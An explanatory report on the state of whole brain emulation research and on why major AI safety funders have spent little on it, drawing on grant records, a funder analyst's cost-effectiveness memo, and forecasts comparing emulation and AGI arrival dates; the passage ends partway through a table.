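# Why major AI safety funders have mostly declined to fund brain emulation

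## What brain emulation is and how a safety funder judges a grant

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for copying a particular brain's structure and working rules into a computer program that would behave as that brain would. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a technical roadmap for it in 2008. Nobody has yet emulated any animal to that standard, though by late 2026 several groups were running models built on the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain.

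An emulated human mind would be a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists emulation as an alternative pathway to AGI that does not depend on progress in machine learning. Some people who worry about AI think this pathway would also be safer. Yet emulation has received little money from safety funders, the philanthropies and donor funds that make grants mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

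"Emulation" has a narrower meaning than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on a person's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Nobody knows what the right level of detail is. Neurons and synapses may be enough, or the program may also have to track hormones, non-neuronal cells and individual molecules.

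### Scanning and functional models

Scanning means recording the structure of a particular brain, currently by slicing or expanding dead tissue and imaging it. Its main product is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. A functional model is the set of rules by which neurons and synapses respond to input and change over time. An emulation needs a scan, a functional model, and a computer powerful enough to run the two together.

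A brain scan alone cannot be run as an emulation. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a connectome as a large table in which each entry counts the synapses from one neuron to another. The table doesn't record how strong a synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily the receiving neuron fires. A neuron with ten synapses onto another might reliably make it fire or barely affect it. The gap shows up in experiments. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) points out that signals measured in the nematode worm spread differently from what its anatomy predicts.

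Conversely, a functional model without a scan lets a programmer simulate billions of generic neurons, but the resulting network isn't based on any actual brain. What an animal has learned is stored largely in which of its neurons connect and how strongly, and the equations for a generic neuron don't include that information.

Researchers have to get the rules from living tissue. They record neurons with implanted electrodes, or make them produce a protein that glows when they are active, and then adjust the model's parameters until its neurons behave like the recorded ones. Recording alone often doesn't settle the parameters, so experimenters also switch chosen neurons on or off and measure what the others do. The field is weakest at measuring living brains. A laboratory can image dead tissue for years but has only minutes or hours with a living brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues,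 no one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously. The closest attempts cover about 80 percent of the brain in a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of a worm. For brains larger than a cubic millimetre, Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, expects researchers to infer activity from structure and molecular data instead, which remains speculative.

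### Two ways to image a brain

Electron microscopy has produced nearly all existing connectomes at the level of single synapses. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick and photograph every section. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron through the stack. It sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or fuses several into one, so people have to proofread the result. By Schons's figures, proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, cuts the human share of the work by a factor of about 80. But even with better tracing, the greyscale images contain little information about the receptors and other molecules that determine how a synapse behaves.

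Expansion microscopy makes small structures visible by enlarging the tissue itself. A laboratory infuses the brain with a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, which swells and stretches the tissue to as much as twenty times its original size. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate objects closer than about 200 nanometres, and many structures in a synapse are ten or twenty times smaller than that, but stretching makes them large enough to see. Dyes can then mark chosen proteins, so that one image shows both a neuron's shape and some of its chemistry. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, gives each neuron its own combination of protein "barcodes", which lets software match severed fragments by colour. If the method works at scale, it will ease proofreading and supply some of the data that a functional model needs. The evidence so far comes from separate demonstrations.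 Zanichelli and colleagues report dense reconstruction in samples of mouse cortex and very fast imaging of entire mouse brains, but the fast systems worked at lower resolution.

### How far the work has got

Even a small brain can be hard to emulate. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have mapped its wiring, or connectome, some ten times, but no one has emulated it. Models that join the connectome to a simulated body reproduce some basic behaviours, but the recordings needed to set their parameters are poor. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's diameter every second and twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow, so experimenters record less than a third of its neurons when it moves freely.

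Most of the recent progress has been on the fruit fly. In 2024 FlyWire, a consortium of neurobiologists and computer scientists, published the wiring of a female's brain, with 139,255 proofread neurons. In September 2026 another consortium published the wiring of a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. This map contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to reconstruct, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

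In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a running model of the female fly brain. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties, set each connection's strength from its synapse count, and tuned one overall constant by trial and error. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that drive feeding, much as in a real fly. They also modeled one form of grooming, but not flight, learning or courtship.

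Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, placed that model in a simulated body in March 2026 and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows the fly walking towards food, grooming and then eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest. The company trained separate controllers to imitate a fly's walking, and the brain model steers them through a handful of neurons. Visual input reaches the brain but hardly affects the body's behaviour. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely absent. Shiu conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

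Neuroscientists objected that the trained parts might be producing all of the behavior. Brunton, Abe, Hu and Tuthill (2026) demonstrated the problem in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a worm's connectome to a fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the hybrid walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the wiring could not have contained instructions for using them. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a model reproduces the brain faithfully. Mineault makes much the same criticism of the fly demonstrations that spread online in September 2026, including one in which a fly brain seemed to play the video game Beat Saber.

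The study by Minnick and colleagues, from October 2026, is better evidence because they trained nothing. They ran 172,433 neurons from a connectome of a female's brain and nerve cord, kept the 2024 model's parameters unchanged, and joined the network to a simulated body through two fixed rules. Odours and looming objects set the firing of sensory neurons, and the firing of leg motor neurons set the gait. Twenty simulated flies searched nine walled arenas for 32 sources of odour and reached 95 percent of them. A control network, in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had its partners shuffled, reached 18 percent. When the team replayed the intact fly's leg commands with the senses switched off, the body found 2 percent. So the measured wiring contributes something that a random network does not. The model could also learn. Weakening certain synapses, as dopamine does in the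 living animal, made it avoid an odour it had previously approached.

The team also tested 15 nerve pathways of known function outside the body, against criteria written in advance, and only seven behaved as they do in the animal. An escape pathway worked only after the researchers manually added an electrical connection that the connectome does not record. An odour activated 68 percent of the cells in the model's learning centre, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly, until the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15 percent of its strength. The gait rule produces the stepping, and the motor neurons only modulate it.

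Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a joint project with Harvard and Google, has produced a draft connectome of about 140,000 neurons from a six-day-old zebrafish, aligned cell by cell with recordings of the same fish's neural activity while it was behaving. Proofreading will take around 35 person-years and is not finished. Harvard has released data from a second fish, with 187,053 cell bodies, for collaborative correction. Meanwhile, in *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior*, Fatehmanesh Vegas, Gornet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on activity data to forecast each neuron's firing from what the fish senses. Its mean error was below 0.02 on a fish outside its training data. The network uses attention, the mechanism behind language models, and is not designed to copy the fish's circuitry, so it is a simulation by the definition above.

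A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, most of them not yet proofread. Current projects aim to reconstruct 2 to 3 percent of the brain. Models of the mouse brain cover single regions, and the best known represents a column of visual cortex. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, says this model has 230,000 neurons, while Schons gives 50,000.

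The human brain has 86 billion neurons. The largest sample imaged at synaptic resolution is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers have fully proofread 104 of its cells. Headlines about human-scale simulation refer to models whose wiring is estimated rather than scanned. In 2024 a team at Fudan University ran 86 billion model neurons at 1/120 of natural speed. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same number with 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. Both groups estimated the wiring from MRI, which cannot show individual neurons or synapses. CerebroSim saves memory by regenerating synapses from a rule on demand, which is possible only because no scan specifies where each one goes. These simulations are impressive tests of computing and suggest that hardware is not the main obstacle, but neither contains any person's connectome.

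### Why people concerned about AI want emulations

Supporters of brain emulation as a way to make AI safer commonly have three hopes. First, a copied human mind would have human values from the start, so its makers would not need to instil them by training, which AI safety researchers find hard to do reliably. Second, developers could copy people of proven judgement and give the copies work that they would not trust to an ordinary AI system, such as AI safety research or the supervision of other machines. Third, researchers could pause, rerun and inspect an emulation to learn how human values work in a brain. Schons took up the subject for reasons of the first kind but has since become less sure of them because AI is advancing so fast. Only the second hope requires copying a particular person, and Schons expects the earliest human emulations to be generic composites of data from many brains.

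### How a safety funder judges a grant

A funder with a fixed budget must choose among worthwhile projects. It usually starts by estimating the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and how much the project could reduce that probability if it succeeded. It then estimates the chance of success, which for emulation includes the chance of succeeding in time. Next, it considers the grant's counterfactual effect, which is the difference the grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a government science agency would have paid for the same microscope a year later, the grant only makes the microscope available a year earlier. Finally, the funder compares the result with the next best use of the money.

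Basis points per billion dollars is a unit for making that comparison. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and the measure counts how many basis points of existential risk a grant removes for each billion dollars spent:

(risk removed if the project works × chance that it works × share due to the grant) ÷ cost in billions of dollars

In an invented example, the risk is 10 percent, and a $50 million emulation project would lower it to 9.9 percent if it worked, a reduction of 10 basis points. The project has a one in five chance of working, so the expected reduction is 2 basis points. There is an even chance that someone else would have funded the same work anyway, which halves the grant's expected effect to 1 basis point. At $50 million, the grant therefore scores 20 basis points per billion dollars. If another project, such as testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour, scores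 30, the funder should choose that one, even though the emulation project would have done some good.

The ranking is sensitive to its inputs. If the chance of success were two in five, emulation would score 40 and rank first. If emulation could arrive only after the dangerous period had passed, it would score zero, however good the science. If the original project also had a one in ten chance of yielding discoveries that speed up dangerous AI and so raise the risk by 10 basis points, its score would fall from 20 to 10. Nobody can measure these inputs directly, so two careful funders' scores for the same proposal can differ by a factor of ten or more.

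## What the large safety funders have said and funded

There is stronger evidence that safety funders have spent little on brain emulation than that they have declined to fund it. Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund supply much of the philanthropic money for AI safety. None of them appears to have announced an emulation programme or published a rule against funding one. Their budgets, grant lists and calls for proposals show where the money goes but seldom explain why other subjects get none. The most specific reasons come from two people who work with these funders and have written about emulation in a personal capacity.

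### The funders and their budgets

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest of the four. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organisation expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. AI is one of about a dozen causes it supports, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its total giving in 2025 at over $1 billion.

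Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants or jobs in the field, says that Longview directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025. It roughly projects about $350 million for 2026 by doubling the increase in the running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Longview also runs a fund open to the public, which received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025.

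The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects and evaluates applications, and donors then make the grants. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. According to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the fund's first round, in 2019, distributed $2 million. By 2025 it was distributing about $35 million a year, and it planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

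The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving. It makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Grants of that size could support a researcher or a workshop but could not equip a scanning laboratory. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts the fund's giving at about $3 million a year, less than in the past, and describes it as in transition.

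### What their grants have gone to

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists most of that year's awards with their amounts and purposes. The largest were $2.0 million to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI, and $1.6 million each to the AI Policy Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. No entry mentions emulation, connectomics or uploading. The closest is $175,000 in general support for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that makes its own grants for emulation among other subjects. Even if Foresight had spent all of it on emulation, that would have been about half a percent of the money recommended. Nearly every entry gives the purpose only as "general support", so a little-known recipient could be doing some brain research that the list does not mention.

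The fund's method of choosing makes this absence slightly more informative. Its evaluators, called Recommenders, estimate how much good each additional dollar would do for each application. Tallinn makes similar estimates of how far to defer to each Recommender, and software combines the two sets of numbers into suggested grants. The Recommenders don't have to agree. AI Safety Camp, a training programme, received $200,000 in 2025 entirely on the advice of Recommenders in one of three tracks. An emulation project would therefore have needed only a few keen supporters among the twelve Recommenders. Presumably no such project applied, or no Recommender thought one good enough to beat the alternatives.

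Tallinn has also reserved money for a specific technology. In 2024 the fund held a separate round for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are controls built into AI chips, and expected to distribute $4.1 million through it. Emulation has had no round of its own, and it is not among Tallinn's priorities as summarised in the bulletin. Those priorities include liability laws, speed limits and off-switches for AI, and more constructive projects such as using AI to assist human intelligence.

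Coefficient Giving's recent announcements suggest a focus on present-day AI. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will expand rigorous research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving chose these examples to illustrate its growth. It made 226 public AI safety grants in 2025, by the bulletin's count, as well as unpublished ones, so these three don't show what all the others were for.

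Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited work on technical governance, policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis, but did not list emulation. It had a deadline of 25 January 2026 and typically offered between $200,000 and $2 million a year. A study of how governments should regulate emulation might have fitted under strategic analysis, but a project to build scanning equipment would not have.

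Grant records for the other two funders are less useful. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021* that the Long-Term Future Fund had paid $982,469 to 18 recipients that month, and that recipients could now opt out of public reports. The fund has not posted a payout report for a long time, so we cannot tell from its published grants whether it has ever supported emulation. Longview moves most of its money by advising private donors. It has a Digital Minds Fund, and an emulation would certainly count as a digital mind, but research on digital minds mostly concerns whether software could be conscious and how people should treat it, rather than how to copy a brain.

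### What silence can and cannot reveal

In late 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, warned outsiders against guessing at its motives. He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of opportunities it came across, that a refusal "says nothing about why we declined to fund them", and that most of the guesses he had encountered were wrong. Often, he wrote, staff thought a project was good but that another funder was better suited to it, or they had other priorities that quarter.

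In the comments under his post, a reader asked whether Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give, was closed to right-of-centre policy work. Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy some time earlier that it did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of it. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and that other donors could step in. The post had mentioned donors' preferences only in general terms, and Muehlhauser disclosed this one because a reader asked. No comparable evidence exists for emulation, but the episode shows that a donor can have a preference against a subject without publishing it, so the lack of a written rule doesn't prove that staff consider every subject on equal terms.

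Outsiders don't know how many applications for emulation work funders have received. Funders rarely publish rejected proposals, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that it will not share their materials beyond its evaluators and other potential funders without permission. Perhaps nobody with a credible plan applied, or several did and lost to stronger projects, or they learned informally that funders weren't interested. A list of grants would look the same in each case, but only some of these cases amount to funders declining emulation.

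Coefficient Giving's official statements bear on the question indirectly. It believes that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, and has set up a team to plan for that case. It expects to keep "saying no to many proposals, even good ones" so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. It says staff time is the main limit on its growth. One could infer that researchers in a slow and unfamiliar branch of neuroscience would struggle to get its attention, since grantmakers would have to learn the subject before judging a proposal.

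The same announcement contains evidence against that inference. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. An unusual idea can evidently be funded quickly when staff like it. Coefficient Giving also says that most of its work would be worth doing even if powerful AI took longer to arrive, and that it wants to leave room for neglected projects that need time, which is how supporters would describe emulation.

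### Brain research for forecasting AI

Open Philanthropy did carry out a substantial investigation of the brain, but to help forecast when AI would be able to do the things people do. In 2019 and 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher there, interviewed neuroscientists and other experts about how much computing the brain does. He published the results in 2020 as *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* If a computer with the brain's capacity is already affordable, only the software is missing, but if such a computer would cost trillions of dollars, human-level AI is probably further away.

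Carlsmith approached the question in four ways. He estimated the computing needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. He took a part of the brain whose function researchers can imitate with software, such as the retina, and scaled up the computing this takes to the whole brain. He used the brain's energy consumption and the physics of computation to look for an upper limit on the computing needed. Finally, he considered how much information neurons can send one another. He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that there was a less than 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> would be needed.

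These figures concern matching the brain's abilities by any means, not copying a particular brain. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his estimate in a widely read forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, which took the brain as a guide to how much computing power machine learning might need. The interviews in Open Philanthropy's archive were part of its work on predicting AI, not early groundwork for emulation.

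### The 2026 round on human self-enhancement

The Survival and Flourishing Fund came closer to the subject in 2026, when it added three themed rounds to its usual programme, covering climate change, animal welfare, and "human self-enhancement and empowerment" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). Each had a budget of $2 million to $4 million, and the organisers wanted to reach projects that earlier rounds might not have supported. Applications for the self-enhancement round closed on 8 July, and the fund planned to announce results by the end of November.

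The description of that round neither mentions emulation nor excludes it. The organisers asked for technical research on enhancement and philosophical work on its use. They were particularly interested in raising human intelligence, which they saw as a way for people to keep pace with AI. An applicant could argue that emulation does this, because a person running as software might eventually think faster or work as several copies. But emulation fits awkwardly with the organisers' examples of enhancement, such as eyeglasses and antibiotics, which improve the lives of living people, whereas scanning currently requires a dead brain. The organisers also worry about AI replacing the human species, and some readers would see emulations as another kind of replacement.

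The fund set few formal obstacles. It accepts applications from charities in most countries and from companies in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In past rounds, more than 95 percent of the applications it evaluated received the small preliminary grant that guarantees full consideration.

Winning over the evaluators would have been harder. One of the round's Recommenders, who posts as tsvibt, gave their views in *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), stressing that these were personal and did not represent the fund. Tsvibt most wants to accelerate reprogenetics, which would let parents make genetic choices for their future children, and hopes it could greatly increase human intelligence. The post lists emulation as another route to that goal, which suggests that tsvibt would have read an emulation proposal rather than dismissing it as off topic. But tsvibt is sceptical of such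 projects, "partly due to difficulty but mainly due to danger", and would have to change their mind about safety before wanting to support one.

Tsvibt was one of several Recommenders and had no final say over grants. They wrote in their post that they would consider related work, namely research into which features of the brain limit intelligence and projects that might produce evidence against their own opinions. A careful study of whether emulation is dangerous could plausibly have qualified, even if an attempt to build an emulation would not have.

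### Damon Binder's memo

Damon Binder's *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) appears to be the fullest published reasoning about emulation by someone at a major safety funder. Binder has a doctorate in physics and studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before joining Open Philanthropy in September 2022. Coefficient Giving's *Damon Binder* lists him as a senior research analyst on its biosecurity team. In *Damon Binder*, his profile for the AI safety training programme MATS, he says he also thinks about whether AI could enable other dangerous technologies.

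Binder concludes that a human emulation is decades away unless AGI comes first and speeds up the work, so it would probably miss the period when decisions about AGI matter most. He argues that even if it came in time, running it would cost far more than getting the same thinking from an AI system, and nobody would have a strong reason to trust it more. He estimates that investing $100 million before AGI would reduce existential risk by 0.3 basis points per billion dollars, which he considers too low, though he thinks a $10 million investment might be worthwhile.

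Binder posted the memo on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and he works on biosecurity rather than AI safety grantmaking, so it shouldn't be read as Coefficient Giving's position. It also dates from 2026, so it cannot have caused anyone to pass over emulation in 2019 or 2023. At most, Binder may have written down arguments that other staff already found persuasive, but whether they did is speculation.

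Binder also limited his question to whether emulations could reduce risk during the first transition to AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He did not consider their possible role in the longer-term future, or whether an emulation would have moral status. Someone who values emulation mainly as a way for human minds to survive over centuries could accept every number in the memo and still want to fund the research.

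Binder presents the calculations as rough. He took much of his technical information from the report by Zanichelli and colleagues and used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for many of the estimates. He says the ideas are his and he edited the main text extensively, but Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations. One reader agreed with the conclusions and called them important, but said almost nobody was reading the post. The memo is therefore much more useful as a worked example of how a funder might reason than as evidence of how any funder has reasoned.

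Funders do not share a single view of emulation. Binder and tsvibt would both be reluctant to fund an attempt at human emulation, but their reasons conflict. Tsvibt objects mainly that it is dangerous, and rejects confident predictions that AGI is close. Timing is central for Binder, who expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. He doubts that grants for emulation would noticeably speed up AI, a danger that critics of emulation commonly raise. Persuading him that AGI was 40 years away would remove much of his objection but would not affect tsvibt's.

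### How 80,000 Hours ranks the subject

80,000 Hours advises people on careers that could do the most good. It does not make the grants at issue here, but many people who work on AI safety have used its advice. It rates emulation "Sometimes recommended" in its profile *Whole brain emulation*. It would like more people to work on the subject but thinks they might do more good on one of its top priorities. It labels the profile "exploratory", so the rating does not rest on a deep investigation.

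80,000 Hours previously used a label for brain emulation that sounds more enthusiastic. A 2022 entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Whole brain emulation*, records that the organisation then called it a "potential highest priority area", meaning it might prove to be a top global challenge if somebody examined it more thoroughly. The change in wording need not mean that 80,000 Hours lost interest, since the earlier phrase described what further study might find and the current one is advice about where to work now.

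80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that research on how to govern emulation could be important, but it is not sure that anyone should try to make emulation arrive sooner. In favour of speeding it up, the organisation draws on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) to suggest that people might understand an emulation better than other AI, that the emulation might keep human motives, and that success in emulating simple animals would give society some warning. Against this, it says that faster progress would bring forward one form of transformative AI, might help engineers build less safe systems inspired by the brain, and could leave humanity to face a second dangerous transition when more capable AI followed. It adds that human motives are not always good and might not survive the move to a digital environment.

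80,000 Hours thinks work on emulation could be extremely valuable if other forms of AI pose a grave existential risk and if research makes emulation substantially more likely to arrive before them. It knew of nobody working full time on whether people should pursue emulation.

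## Whether emulation could arrive before AGI

Binder's objection that emulation would come too late to affect decisions about AGI is a personal view, and no safety funder has published it as its own. The objection compares forecasts for emulation and AGI, so its strength depends on how far apart the two technologies would actually arrive.

### When a human emulation might arrive

Schons expects a convincing emulation of a mouse in the 2030s and of a human by the late 2040s. Schons calls these dates optimistic, and they assume that researchers first emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a larval zebrafish. That first step could take three to eight years, judging by trends in the technology and dozens of conversations with experts. The mouse could take ten years longer than forecast and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would put a human emulation between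 the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

Other published dates are similar. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "a few decades away", but one of the institute's scientists co-wrote the 2025 report with Schons, so this is hardly an independent estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes an estimate of a roughly 50 percent chance by 2064 to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. That is compatible with a forecast that has an optimistic date in the late 2040s and a tail into the 2090s, since its midpoint could easily fall in the 2060s.

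All these dates refer to a first working model, which might not be able to learn. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, Binder interprets Schons's forecast as describing a brain whose synapses never change in strength. That interpretation may be too harsh, because Schons lists changes in wiring among the things any emulation must include. But Zanichelli and colleagues say their report offers only a glimpse of how synapses change, and Binder reads their estimates of the computing required as leaving out lasting changes.

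A brain changes on several timescales. A neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds, and researchers have known the equations for that response for decades. Over the next few seconds, a busy synapse may temporarily strengthen or weaken. Lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours, and neurons grow and prune synapses over days to weeks. The slower processes depend on more complicated chemistry, and researchers understand them less well. Binder thinks an emulation with only the fast processes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories.

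The slow rules are hard to measure because an experimenter would have to follow the same synapses for hours or days inside an intact brain, and scanning dead tissue gives only a single snapshot. According to Binder, nobody has tried to work out the full rules for even one of the hundreds of neuron types in the human brain. The fly model that learned to avoid an odour used one simple rule at one set of synapses.

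Small mistakes in an emulation's learning rules could matter a great deal. Binder points out that people can lose large amounts of brain tissue and still think and speak, while a sedative or a few nights without sleep can impair memory. He infers that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would resemble the original person after years of taking a drug, recognisable but changed in mood and personality. An emulation meant to do safety research would need to remember what it read that morning and still be the trustworthy person its makers chose. Schons's late-2040s model is a generic brain, so a useful emulation of a particular person would presumably come later.

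### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts for AGI are harder to compare because forecasters choose different milestones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which they define as an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Their median dates are November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), assuming that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

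One of their methods is simple enough to reproduce. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes programmers at these companies twice as fast, and that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. Full automation of coding corresponds to a speed-up of about 20, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19:

log<sub>2</sub>(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The starting figure is a judgement between conflicting measurements. A study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found a speed-up of at most 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low, while staff at Anthropic reported an average of 4 times in an internal survey. Starting from 1.2 would delay the date by only about a year, because the growth is exponential, but a slower doubling time would have a larger effect.

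Others expect AI to go well beyond coding almost as soon. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance of an AI capable of overthrowing a government within a year if nothing slows progress.

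In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. They were closer on the chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, which Erdil put at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argues that no single laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, but he gives no date.

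### How much the forecasts overlap

Even Erdil's median falls several years before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. Binder concludes that the two sets of dates hardly overlap and that nearly everyone who has considered the question agrees.

The median forecasts put AGI before emulation, but the tails overlap. Lifland gives a 10 percent chance that the Automated Coder arrives after October 2070, and Halstead gives the same chance that it arrives after January 2050. AGI would presumably come later than an AI that only replaces programmers. The older estimate gives emulation a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2064. If the two arrival dates are independent, combining this with Lifland's 10 percent gives at least a 5 percent chance that emulation comes first. Neither source makes this calculation, and Kokotajlo's forecast would give a much smaller figure, since he is 90 percent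 confident of an Automated Coder by April 2030.

The arrival dates of emulation and AGI are unlikely to be independent. A long stall in AI would also deprive brain researchers of better software, although microscopes could keep improving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the related point that progress or stagnation in deep learning may not affect emulation to the same degree. A funder who accepted the 5 percent estimate would discount emulation heavily because of timing, but not to zero.

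### The early hope of making emulation come first

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman considered whether people could deliberately change the order in which emulation and AGI arrive. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on their joint work, Salamon treated emulation as a step toward safe AGI. Emulated researchers could build AGI faster than ordinary ones, so the period with emulations but no AGI would be short. It might still give people a better chance of building AGI safely.

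The hoped-for benefit came from speed. Suppose one country leads its rivals by four years and reaches emulation first. If its emulations think a thousand times faster than people, they have 4,000 years of thinking time in which to design safety measures before the rivals catch up. (Binder expects early emulations to run at no more than about five times human speed, which would turn the same lead into 20 years.)

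Salamon then asked, "can we make it come first?", and said she was most uncertain about this part. Emulation needed computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, the study of how to turn brain data into working models. She thought hardware would be hard to speed up, while computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and research money could help with it. She also worried that progress in all three would speed up brain-like AI. She concluded that accelerating emulation was at least worth investigating.

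Since then the AI industry has built enormous amounts of hardware for its own purposes, but limited knowledge of the rules by which neurons operate remains a bottleneck. AGI also looks much closer. The Foresight Institute says that shorter AGI timelines led some people to ask whether emulation could be accelerated enough to arrive first, or at least soon enough to help. Those timelines made overtaking AGI seem both more urgent and less feasible. At the institute's 2023 workshop, Sandberg gave a talk on the relationship between emulation and AGI, with "Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?" in its title (*2023 WBE Workshop Report*, 2023).

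Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, treats emulation as insurance in case AGI does not arrive soon. The argument starts from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that AGI will come "this decade or bust". Aschenbrenner reasoned that companies are increasing their spending on AI at a rate they cannot sustain, so progress should slow if AGI has not arrived by about 2030. Emulation would then have time to catch up, but only if the slowdown is long, because Schons's optimistic date for emulation is nearly two decades after 2030.

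### Building an emulation after AGI

Salamon also mentioned that people might use a partly controlled AGI to build emulations, which could then help build more advanced AI safely. Binder estimates how long this would take if AGI arrived tomorrow and money for equipment were plentiful. He divides the work into three steps, most of which have to happen in order.

| Step | Shortest | Longest | Main limit on speed |
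|---|---|---|---|
| Functional model | 3 months | 12 months | Cultured neurons need 1 to 3 months to mature |
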